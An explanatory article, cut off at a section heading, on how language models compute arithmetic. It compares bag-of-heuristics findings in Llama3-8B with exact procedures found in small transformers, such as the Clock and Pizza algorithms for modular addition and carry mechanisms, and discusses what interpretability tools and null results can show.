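# Heuristics or a dedicated mechanism: how language models produce correct arithmetic answers, and what a null result shows

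## What is the difference between a mechanism, a heuristic and a memorised answer?

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Nobody programs these models to subtract, but many can complete "226 − 68 =" with 158 in a single step. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the computations inside trained neural networks, use such problems as a test case because each has one correct answer, a short script can generate thousands of variants, and a network could reach the answer in at least three different ways.

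The model might run the column procedure that children learn at school. Since 8 is larger than 6, the procedure borrows 1 from the tens column and takes 8 from 16, which leaves 8. The tens column now holds 1, which is less than 6, so the procedure borrows again and takes 6 from 11, which leaves 5. The hundreds column is left with 1. The procedure passes through definite intermediate values (an 8, a borrow, a 5, another borrow) and is the same for every pair of numbers.

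The model might instead combine many partial rules. Suppose one rule raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180 when the two numbers are roughly that far apart. Another raises the score of every answer ending in 8 when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8. A third uses only remainders on division by 3. Since 226 leaves 1 and 68 leaves 2, it raises the score of every answer that leaves 2. Dozens or hundreds of answers satisfy any one of these rules, but only 158 satisfies all three. The range and the last digit leave 158, 168 and 178, and the remainder excludes the last two. So 158 gets the highest total score, although no part of the model has subtracted 68 from 226. These rules are invented, but they resemble those that *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reported in real models, including a unit that is most active on subtraction problems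 with answers between 150 and 180.

Or the model might have memorised "226 − 68 = 158" during training, much as people memorise 7 × 8 = 56. It would then need a separate entry for each problem. With both numbers between 0 and 300, the range that Nikankin and colleagues used, there are 45,451 subtraction problems whose answer is not negative.

A dedicated mechanism, then, is a set of components inside the model that computes the answer by one procedure, with identifiable intermediate values, for all inputs of a task. The school method is only one candidate; any single procedure would qualify. A heuristic is a partial rule that responds to a surface pattern in the input and raises the score of the answers compatible with it. Nikankin and colleagues gave the name "bag of heuristics" to a collection of many independent heuristics whose summed effects select the answer. Memorisation means storing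 individual question and answer pairs without any rule that covers several of them. (The phrase "heuristic explanation" also names an unrelated programme, which *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develop, of formal, probabilistic arguments about how networks behave.)

These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. A bag of heuristics is loosely an algorithm too, since it is a fixed computation that turns inputs into outputs, but it lacks a single procedure that computes the same kinds of intermediate values for every problem. A heuristic that covers only two or three problems is also hard to tell from a few memorised pairs. Nikankin and colleagues describe their heuristics as memorised rules, somewhere between a robust algorithm and a store of answers. One model could also combine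 all three, for example by recalling the answer to 7 × 8 but using partial rules for 226 − 68.

The categories still make different predictions, and most of the experiments on arithmetic exploit those differences.

| | New inputs | Errors | Removing a few components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated mechanism | Correct across the whole task, including pairs of numbers absent from training | Systematic, and traceable to one step, such as a missing borrow | The same kind of error on every problem that needs the missing step |
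| Bag of heuristics | Correct where enough rules overlap, with patchy failures elsewhere | Wrong answers that satisfy many of the rules | A partial loss, concentrated on problems that match the missing rules |
| Memorisation | Failure on pairs absent from training | Dependent on which pairs the model stored | Loss of particular answers, with their neighbours intact |

A single wrong answer is weak evidence of how a model does arithmetic, because different methods can produce the same error. If a model completes "226 − 68 =" with 168, it could be using a column procedure that drops the first borrow, a set of heuristics that get the range and last digit right but include no rule about remainders, or a memorised answer to a nearby problem, 236 − 68. The distribution of errors over thousands of problems is more informative, since a faulty borrow should cause errors only in problems that need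 borrowing. Even then, several explanations can fit the model's behaviour, so researchers also examine its internal computations.

### The parts of a transformer that matter for arithmetic

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or numbers, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a residual stream, in which each position in the text has its own vector and every layer of the network adds to it. Both attention heads and feed-forward layers make these additions. Attention heads move information between positions, for instance from the token "226" to the final "=". Feed-forward layers, usually called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), process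 each position separately.

An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons, and for arithmetic these turn out to be the most useful unit of study. A neuron has an activation, a number that depends on how well the current residual stream matches the pattern to which the neuron responds, and an output vector, which training has fixed. On each input the neuron adds its activation times its output vector to the stream. For neurons with activations n₁, n₂, … and output vectors v₁, v₂, …, the output of the layer is

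n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …

After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream at the final position with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a logit, which is its score as a possible next token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, the logit of "158" is also a sum, with one term from each component. A normalisation step complicates this slightly, but analysts commonly treat it as a fixed rescaling. A neuron's direct contribution to the logit of a token w is n × (v · u_w), where u_w is the fixed vector for w.

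A bag of heuristics can work because the neurons' contributions to a logit add up. A neuron with activation 2 whose output vector has a dot product of 0.15 with the vector for "158" adds 0.3 to the logit of 158. It adds similar amounts to the logits of neighbouring numbers, and the probability of 158 barely changes. Ten neurons with different patterns that each add 0.3 to the logit of 158 raise it by 3, and in softmax a lead of 3 logits means odds of about 20 to 1. Some neurons also work indirectly, by writing a fact about one of the numbers into the residual stream for later layers to use, and their direct contribution to the answer's logit can be close to zero.

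Most of the studies use only numbers that form a single token. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, according to Nikankin and colleagues; in the older open models GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, the limit is 520. "226 − 68 =" is then four tokens long and its answer is one token, so the model must finish the whole computation at one position, in one pass through the network. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) uses three Llama-3 models for this reason. An answer of several tokens would take several passes, and the model would already have the first digits in its input when it produced the later ones.

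The column procedure works on separate digits, so a model that receives 226 as one token must recover the digits before it could use any such procedure. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which read numbers digit by digit might give a different result. Their finding is therefore limited to a handful of models and one way of tokenizing numbers.

### Probes, patching and ablation

Researchers use three basic tools to connect these components with an answer.

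A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a quantity from a model's internal activations. To look for an answer such as 158, a researcher runs the model on thousands of arithmetic problems, records the residual stream at one layer and one position, and trains the classifier to predict the correct answer from the recording. The classifier's accuracy on problems held out of training shows how well the answer can be read at that layer and position. Repeating this at every layer shows roughly where in the network the answer becomes readable. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer reliably only at the final position, from about halfway through the network onward.

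A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this gap between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method, and describes experiments in which probes recovered properties that were of no use for the model's own task. In arithmetic, a sufficiently powerful probe with access to both operands could also learn to subtract by itself, and its accuracy would then reflect the probe's computation rather than the model's. Linear probes reduce this risk. Hewitt and Liang offer another safeguard, which is to train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels. If it does nearly as well on those, it is memorising.

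Activation patching goes further, because it changes the computation and records the effect. With one of the pairs of problems that Nikankin and colleagues give as an example, it runs like this:

1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and save its internal activations.
2. Run the model on "226 − 68 =", but overwrite the activation of one component at one position with the saved one.
3. Compare the probabilities of 158 and 38 with their values in the undisturbed run.
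4. Repeat for every component and position, and average over many pairs of problems.

If the patch makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component carries information that matters for the answer. Nikankin and colleagues put this into one number, the average of two relative changes:

E = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

Here P is a probability before the patch and P\* is the same probability after it. If a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003 and cuts that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, the two terms are 2 and 1, and E is 1.5.

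Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that activation patching traces only the difference between the two inputs. Patching between "226 − 68 =" and "226 + 68 =" finds components that handle the operator. Patching between "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =" finds components that handle anything about the problem, without separating the operator from the operands. A component that only signals that a number comes next has the same activation in both runs, so patching doesn't detect it.

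The direction of patching also matters. Copying activations from the other problem into the run on 226 − 68 tests whether a component is necessary for the answer 158, while copying them the other way tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the output alone, knocking out one of them changes nothing, even though each is sufficient. A stricter test related to patching, the variable swap, transfers a single intermediate value, such as a borrow, between runs and checks whether the model gives the exact answer that a proposed procedure predicts.

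Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's contribution altogether. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, which keeps what is common across those inputs and removes what is specific to the current problem. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations and may push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

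Both forms can understate a component's role. Some networks contain backup components that become active only when the usual ones fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. The role of a heuristic can be understated too. If ten rules favour 158 and a researcher removes one, the model will often still answer 158, even if the removed rule normally contributes to that answer.

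### How much of the behaviour a circuit accounts for

Patching ranks a model's components by importance. Researchers keep the important ones and call them a circuit, meaning the subset of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task, whatever procedure those components carry out. Some definitions also require the subset to be minimal, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that studies typically don't claim to have found the smallest one.

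To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance survives. This share is the circuit's faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(empty)) / (NL(model) − NL(empty))

The normalised logit, NL, is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit of any token. NL(c) is its value when the researchers mean-ablate every component outside the circuit c. NL(empty) is its value when they mean-ablate every component, and NL(model) is its value in the intact model. NL(model) equals 1 because the study uses only problems that the model gets right, so the correct answer has the largest logit.

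Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves. In the intact model, let 158 have a logit of 20, the largest, so that NL(model) = 20/20 = 1. With everything ablated, 158 has a logit of 6 and some other token leads with 15, so NL(empty) = 6/15 = 0.4. With only the circuit at work, 158 reaches 17.1 while 168 leads with 18, so NL(c) = 17.1/18 = 0.95. Then

F(c) = (0.95 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.92

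The circuit recovers 92 per cent of the performance by this measure, but it gives the wrong answer on this problem. The normalised logit is a stand-in for accuracy. A high F means that the correct answer comes close to the top on average, not that the circuit solves that percentage of problems. The figure of 0.96 that Nikankin and colleagues report for Llama3-8B is this kind of score, so it is better read alongside their later tests of accuracy.

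Papers also measure faithfulness in different ways. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes addition and subtraction, keep the same fraction but replace the normalised logit with the difference between the logit of the correct answer and the logit of the answer to the other problem in the pair. They also point out that researchers use the word for two separate goals: finding the components that help performance, and finding every component with a measurable effect, including those that hurt performance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares the ablation methods of a series of well-known circuit studies and finds that no two are identical. Two circuits from different papers may therefore have little in common even if both have a faithfulness of 0.9.

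### Where the computation happens and what procedure it follows

Finding a circuit shows which components produce 158, but not how they do it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) say in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a full explanation needs both a location in the network and an algorithm that runs there. Mueller and colleagues divide their benchmark the same way, with one track for locating circuits and another for locating the variables of a proposed causal model.

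Even in a very small network, knowing which components produce an answer does not determine what procedure they carry out. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the possible sub-networks. Many different sub-networks reproduced the function without error, and a single one could be interpreted as several incompatible sequences of logic gates, all consistent with its activations. Nobody can enumerate the sub-networks of a large language model, so it is uncertain whether large models are equally ambiguous. But the result shows that perfect faithfulness is not enough to conclude that a circuit runs the procedure a researcher had in mind.

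Llama3-8B has what would ordinarily be called a dedicated circuit for arithmetic, but researchers who examined its neurons classified them as heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. Naganna and colleagues later reported that the model uses the same compact core of late-layer neurons whether the problem is an equation, a word problem or a line of Python code.

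The common summary that language models have "no dedicated circuit" for arithmetic is, taken literally, false for the models in question. The claim at issue is that the circuit does not follow one procedure with identifiable intermediate values. To rebut it, a sceptic must show such a procedure, because a circuit alone, however faithful, is not enough.

Here, a null result means a search for a dedicated mechanism that does not find one. It covers only the model and range of numbers tested, the tools used, and the procedures the researchers thought to look for. It differs from the positive finding that models use heuristics to produce their answers, although papers tend to report the two together. Most of the experiments by Nikankin and colleagues support the positive finding by locating heuristics and showing that removing them lowers accuracy. The absence of an algorithm is a further inference.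 In their web summary, Nikankin and colleagues first call a separate algorithmic mechanism "unlikely" but later refer to the "current lack of an arithmetic algorithm". "Unlikely" is the weaker and safer wording, and how much more anyone can conclude depends on whether the search would have found a mechanism if one existed.

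## What does a dedicated arithmetic mechanism look like?

The best examples of a dedicated arithmetic mechanism come from small transformers trained only on arithmetic. In several of these networks, researchers found a mechanism whose intermediate values they could measure and change. Because the mechanism is known, these networks can serve as positive controls. Testing a search method on them shows whether it can find a mechanism that exists, which helps to know before relying on a search that found none.

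### The Clock algorithm

The most thoroughly studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where five hours after 9 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that the numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. Each input is two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign. The training set held 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible problems.

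Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by treating them as angles. On a 12-hour dial, each hour is 30°, so 9 lies at 270° and 5 at 150°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2.

The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and its sine, so it needs a way to get the coordinates of the sum from those of the two numbers. Two identities from school trigonometry do this. With w for the angle between neighbouring numbers (30° here), they are

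cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The coordinates of 9 are 0 and −1, and those of 5 are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 60°.

To read out the answer, the network gives every candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. For 9 + 5, the candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1. A further identity turns this score into a weighted sum of the two values that the network already has:

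cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The weights cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate, so the network's output matrices can store them.

On one dial, the right answer outscores its neighbours by only 0.13 with 12 positions and about 0.0015 with 113. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from several dials, each with the numbers in a different order. For example, on a second 12-hour dial with steps of 150° instead of 30°, 1 and 3 lie far from the right answer, 2, and score −0.87. Across both dials, 2 gets a total of 2, and the next-highest total is 1, for 0 and 4. The main network in the study used five such dials, or frequencies. Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication, but later papers mostly call it the Clock algorithm.

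Every dial in the Clock applies the same formula to every problem. A sum of five cosines, with five fitted coefficients, accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits over all 12,769 problems and all 113 candidate answers. A bag of heuristics, in which each rule covers a different part of the input, would have no such short description. The Clock does resemble a bag of heuristics in one respect, since each dial contributes a partial score and only the total identifies the answer.

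### Evidence for the Clock

Some of the evidence comes from measuring the network. The vectors for the input numbers have substantial strength at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variation in activation. The matrix that converts neuron activations into logits is almost exactly a combination of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activations.

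A good fit can be a coincidence, so the interventions are stronger evidence. Nanda and colleagues replaced components with the formulas they believed those components computed, which is a stricter test than faithfulness. When they overwrote the 433 neurons' activations with values from the formulas, the network's loss (its penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability) rose by only 3 per cent, and its accuracy did not change.

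They also removed frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five raised the loss sharply, while keeping only the five lowered it by 70 per cent. In another test, they kept only the part of the neurons' output outside the ten directions. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

### Sudden generalisation during training

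In the same network, memorisation gave way to a mechanism during training. Early on, the network reached perfect accuracy on the training problems but failed on unseen ones. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), its accuracy on the unseen problems climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Since Nanda and colleagues knew the final procedure, they could go back through the training run and look for it. They used two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits, and it falls as the Clock takes shape. Excluded loss is the loss on the training problems when those five frequencies are missing. It rises once the network depends on the Clock for answers that it previously recalled. The two measures divide the run into three phases:

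1. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training problems and made no use of the key frequencies.
2. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the Clock formed, although accuracy on unseen problems barely moved.
3. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network shed its memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen problems jumped.

The mechanism was therefore largely in place well before it showed in the network's behaviour. Someone who tested the network at epoch 9,000 with unseen problems alone would have concluded that it had only memorised answers. This limits the behavioural predictions in the previous section. Failure on new inputs shows that memorised answers dominate the output, but a partly built mechanism may exist alongside them.

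The changeover depends on weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks a network's weights. The Clock solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. The networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and the delay disappeared when there was enough training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes an influential account that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Researchers used that account to predict that grokking could also run in reverse, and then confirmed it.

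None of this explains why training arrives at angles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training doesn't have to find sines and cosines just because a network can represent modular addition with them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a partial answer for two-layer networks, where the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with.

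### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock requires a network to multiply a value that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this because the weights it computes from one token multiply the information it moves from another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight and so cannot multiply the inputs. Both solved the task, but only the one with ordinary attention used the Clock.

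The other network used a procedure that Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 9 (at 270°) and 5 (at 150°) lies inside the circle at 210°, halfway from the centre to the rim. The midpoint between 0 and 2, which also sum to 2, lies at 30°, on the opposite side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 2 lie on the straight line through these two points. Every other answer has its own line, and the areas around the lines look like slices of a pizza, so the network only needs to determine which slice contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values, which the common ReLU neurons compute easily.

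The procedure is least reliable for pairs on opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour dial, 10 + 4 is 2 and 9 + 3 is 0, but both midpoints fall at the centre, so the procedure cannot distinguish the two sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, though some come close. The network compensates by combining several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

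The two procedures give a candidate c slightly different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 9 + 5 this distance is 0.5, so the correct answer still scores highest, but only half as high as it would in the Clock. Tests based on this difference can distinguish the two procedures even when every answer is right.

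| Test | Expected result | Network with ordinary attention | Network with constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity: does a small change to the vector for a affect the score in the same way as a small change to the vector for b? | Near 100% for the Pizza, which uses only the average of the two vectors | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance: how much does the correct answer's score vary among problems with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation overall? | Low for the Pizza, high for the Clock | 0.85 | 0.17 |
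| Circle isolation: what happens to accuracy when only one circle remains? | For the Pizza, failure at particular differences a − b | No dependence on a − b | Accuracy falls to zero at some values of a − b |

Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the logits of the constant-attention network after isolating one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent even though this network does not use the Clock. A researcher who had considered only the Clock could easily have taken that 75 per cent as support for it. A good fit is therefore stronger evidence when researchers have compared it with the fit of a rival procedure.

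Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept, and found a sharp switch from the Pizza procedure to the Clock procedure as that amount increased. Wider networks switched only at higher levels of attention. All the networks in this comparison answered every held-out problem correctly, so their accuracy could not show which procedure they used.

Many of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers on circles by the study's strict criterion, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left their procedures for future work. These very small networks perform a simple task perfectly, and the researchers' inability to name their procedures does not show that the networks have none.

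Later papers question whether the Clock and the Pizza are two different algorithms. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from several of its remainders. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that both compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps. These claims are compatible with the tests above, since two procedures can differ in detail and agree at a more abstract level. The details still matter for experiments, because an intervention has to target particular intermediate values. A search for the products that the Clock computes would find nothing in a Pizza network, even though that network also follows one rule for all inputs.

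### Addition with carries

Modular addition has no columns or carries. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied ordinary addition, which has both, in a one-layer transformer that receives two five-digit numbers with one token per digit. The network outputs its answer from left to right, so it must output the leading digit before any of the digits to the right, where carries start. Its training covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible problems, far too few for memorisation to explain its low loss on new ones.

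Quirke and Barez broke addition down into three subtasks for each column:

- Base Add adds the two digits and keeps the last digit of the result, so 7 and 5 give 2.
- Make Carry 1 checks whether the digits sum to 10 or more.
- Make Sum 9 checks whether they sum to exactly 9, in which case a carry from the right will pass through the column.

For a digit in the middle of the answer, one attention head performs Base Add on that column. A second head checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry or sums to 9, and a third checks for a carry one column further right. The MLP layer then combines the three results. When the researchers ablated the Base Add head, the loss on problems without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP layer stores the correct digit for each of the 60 possible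 combinations of results, but they say they have not shown this experimentally.

Their account predicts a specific failure. In 45 + 55 = 100, the hundreds digit depends on a carry that starts two columns away, in the units, and passes through a tens column that sums to 9. The heads can cover that distance. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry has to pass through two such columns, which is one more than the heads can cover, so by the rule above the thousands digit would be 0 instead of 1. Quirke and Barez tested problems of this kind and found high loss on them, as predicted. An error that follows from the proposed procedure is stronger evidence for it than another correct answer, which almost any account would predict.

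To remove the failure, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 networks, most of them with two or three layers, and filled much of the training data with long chains of carries and borrows. Of these networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million test problems. The researchers then studied the accurate networks and derived a new procedure that gives each column one of three states: 1 if the digits sum to 10 or more, 0 if they sum to 8 or less, and U, for uncertain, if they sum to 9. A column marked U takes its state from the column to its right.

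In 555 + 448, for example, the tens and hundreds columns each sum to 9, so whether they carry depends on the column to their right. The units sum to 13 and produce a carry, which passes through the tens and then the hundreds. The network therefore has the information it needs to begin its answer, 1003, with a 1.

Subtraction works the same way, with borrows instead of carries. In 226 − 68, subtracting column by column and wrapping around below zero gives 2, 6 and 8. The units and tens columns each need a borrow, so the procedure takes 1 from the tens and 1 from the hundreds, which leaves 158. When a column's two digits are equal, whether it needs a borrow depends on the columns to its right.

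Quirke and colleagues checked this account by automatically searching every network for attention heads and MLP layers that performed each subtask at a suitable position and in the right order. They then tested the candidates by ablation. All 27 accurate networks that did addition, alone or with subtraction, had the required parts, although different heads performed the subtasks in different networks. In four networks, the researchers also exchanged only the carry that decided a digit. That digit changed as the procedure predicted, and control swaps that left the carry the same had no such effect.

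They also tested whether the parts they had found were sufficient, by mean-ablating all but 48 of the 152 components in one five-digit network. The network kept 94 per cent of its accuracy on addition, but none when a random 48 were left intact instead. Under a harsher form of ablation, it kept 62 per cent with the original 48.

Ablating one component at a time can give a null result even for components that are part of the mechanism, and this happened in a network far smaller than any modern language model. The network both added and subtracted six-digit numbers, and the identified components retained only about half of its accuracy on subtractions with positive answers. The search had missed several attention heads that deliver the borrow. Three heads did the same job, so ablating any one of them changed almost nothing, but patching all three together changed the digit every time. Once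 the researchers restored about ten missing components, accuracy returned to at least 94 per cent of the original. They noticed the gap only because they had tested whether the identified components were sufficient on their own.

### A carry in a multiplication network

Carries are harder in multiplication because they can be much larger than 1 and each middle digit of the answer depends on many pairs of input digits. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. With a space between digits, their best network got 89 per cent of the answers exactly right, and two others with different random starting weights got 80 and 78 per cent. The one network they trained without spaces got 1 per cent.

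A transformer predicts each token at the position of the token before it. When spaces separate the digits, the network predicts every digit at a space, which has no digit of its own to represent. Satariyan and colleagues found that the residual stream's values at these positions formed a ring. In the middle layers, the angle around the ring corresponded to the size of the incoming carry, which ranged from 0 to 30.

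To test whether the network uses this angle, Satariyan and colleagues did a form of variable swap. In long multiplication, each digit depends on the sum of the products in its column and the carry from the right. If the products sum to 47 and the carry is 10, the total is 57 and the digit is 7. With a carry of 5, the total would be 52 and the digit 2. They paired problems with the same column sum but different carries, copied the vector at the space from one run to the other, and checked for the exact digit that the new carry implied.

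For the thousands column, the swap produced that digit in 46, 67 and 84 per cent of cases after the third, fourth and fifth layers respectively. In a test averaged over two of the networks, swaps between carries that differed by other amounts shifted the digit as predicted in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. In the next column to the left, where the network first assembled the carry at a neighbouring position, the same swap after the fifth layer worked in only 15 per cent of cases. Most of the remaining errors were off by exactly 1. A carry that is slightly too large or too small would produce such errors, but so would a small error in how the network represents digits.

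This is good evidence for an intermediate value, but it does not fully explain the mechanism. Because the paired problems had the same column sum, the swapped vector might hold the column's total after the carry instead of the carry itself. Satariyan and colleagues also did not identify how the network computes the carry or which attention heads move it.

Satariyan and colleagues see their result as complementary to the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues reported in pretrained, general-purpose language models. They think those models never had to learn a systematic carry from their training data, and that the format had no separate position for the carry. This is plausible, especially for models that read 226 as a single token. But they didn't test it on any pretrained model, and it is uncertain why spaces help even in their own networks. Spaces may help by giving the carry its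 own position, but the extra tokens also give the network more positions at which to compute. Satariyan and colleagues leave separating these two explanations to future work.

### How these networks differ from a language model

Each of these networks computes its answer from a few variables: a handful of angles, a three-way state for each column, or the size of a carry. The same rule connects the variables for every input, so researchers could write it as a formula or a short program. The rule also let them predict the specific effect of an intervention, such as which digit would appear after a swap or which sums the network would get wrong, rather than just a general fall in accuracy.

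A general language model learns under very different conditions. The small networks learned only arithmetic, and their designers often pushed them towards a general solution. Nanda and colleagues used strong weight decay, Quirke and colleagues used difficult cases for 60 per cent of their training data, and Satariyan and colleagues included more problems with many carries. Sums are a tiny share of a language model's training text, and most are probably easy, so rules that work for most of them may be good enough.

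The search is also much harder in a large model. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one layer with 512 neurons and a single circuit, and they expected larger models to have more circuits, and larger ones. Even in Quirke and colleagues' small networks, many components served both addition and subtraction. In a language model, the components used for arithmetic may also serve unrelated tasks, which would make any one variable harder to isolate.

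Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their findings transfer to large language models. Other researchers argue that pretrained models use a version of the Clock, or look for carries inside them, but this requires evidence from those models. The experiments on small networks show that transformers can learn exact procedures and that existing tools can recover some of them at this scale. These experiments did not measure how often the tools would miss a similar procedure in a model with billions of parameters.

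## What evidence could rule out heuristics?

Correct answers cannot rule out heuristics, because partial rules can together give the right answer every time. Suppose a network has one rule for each pair of remainders on division by 7, such as "if the first number leaves 2 and the second leaves 5, raise the score of every answer that leaves 4". That takes 49 rules, and the same scheme takes 121 for 11 and 169 for 13. Together, these 339 rules solve every subtraction problem with whole numbers up to 1,000 and a non-negative answer, because no two numbers from 0 to 1,000 leave the same three remainders. For 226 − 68, the rules raise the scores of answers that leave 4 on division by 7, 4 on division by 11 and 2 on division by 13, and 158 is the only number in that range that meets all three conditions.

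Correct answers also can't distinguish one procedure from another, as the Clock and Pizza networks showed. Finding an intermediate value with a probe isn't enough either, because the model may not use the value where the probe finds it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, compared probes with interventions in BERT, an older language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could read one intermediate value, the logical relation between two noun phrases, at nearly every location they tried, but interventions showed that only a few of those locations affected the model's judgement in the way that value should. Dalton (2026) found the same gap in arithmetic in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. A probe could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3, an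 open 7-billion-parameter model, but pushing the activations in the direction the probe had learned did not change the carry correctly.

Six kinds of test give better evidence because a dedicated mechanism and a set of heuristics would produce different results on them. Each test still leaves some explanations open.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar problems

A dedicated mechanism should work on any numbers it can represent, whether or not they appeared in training, while heuristics should fail where the training data gave the network no reason to learn a rule. For example, a rule for answers between 150 and 180 does not help with an answer of 1,450, and rules learned from sums with one carry may fail on 4,567 + 5,433, which carries in every column.

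Random problems rarely contain long chains of carries, so they are a poor test of whether a model uses heuristics or a real carry procedure. For each number length, Dalton's test set has 16 problems without carries, 16 with one isolated carry, 16 in which a carry passes through every column, 64 random problems balanced by number of carries, and 16 distractors, whose digits suggest carrying but produce no long chain. A heuristic based on how the digits look should fail on the distractors, while a real carry procedure should solve them.

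High accuracy on unfamiliar problems would count against narrow rules but not against all heuristics, because rules about last digits and remainders hold for numbers of any size. Failure on those problems would not show that a model relies on heuristics, either. The one-layer network that Quirke and Barez studied had an identifiable procedure and still failed when a carry had to pass through too many digits.

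Pretrained models add two complications. First, researchers seldom know everything in the training data. Dalton found little exact overlap between the longer test problems and Olmo-3's public post-training data, but could not rule out that the model had seen the problems earlier in training. Second, in a model such as Llama3-8B, numbers above 1,000 take more than one token, so testing on larger numbers also changes the input format.

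### Whether the same components serve every problem

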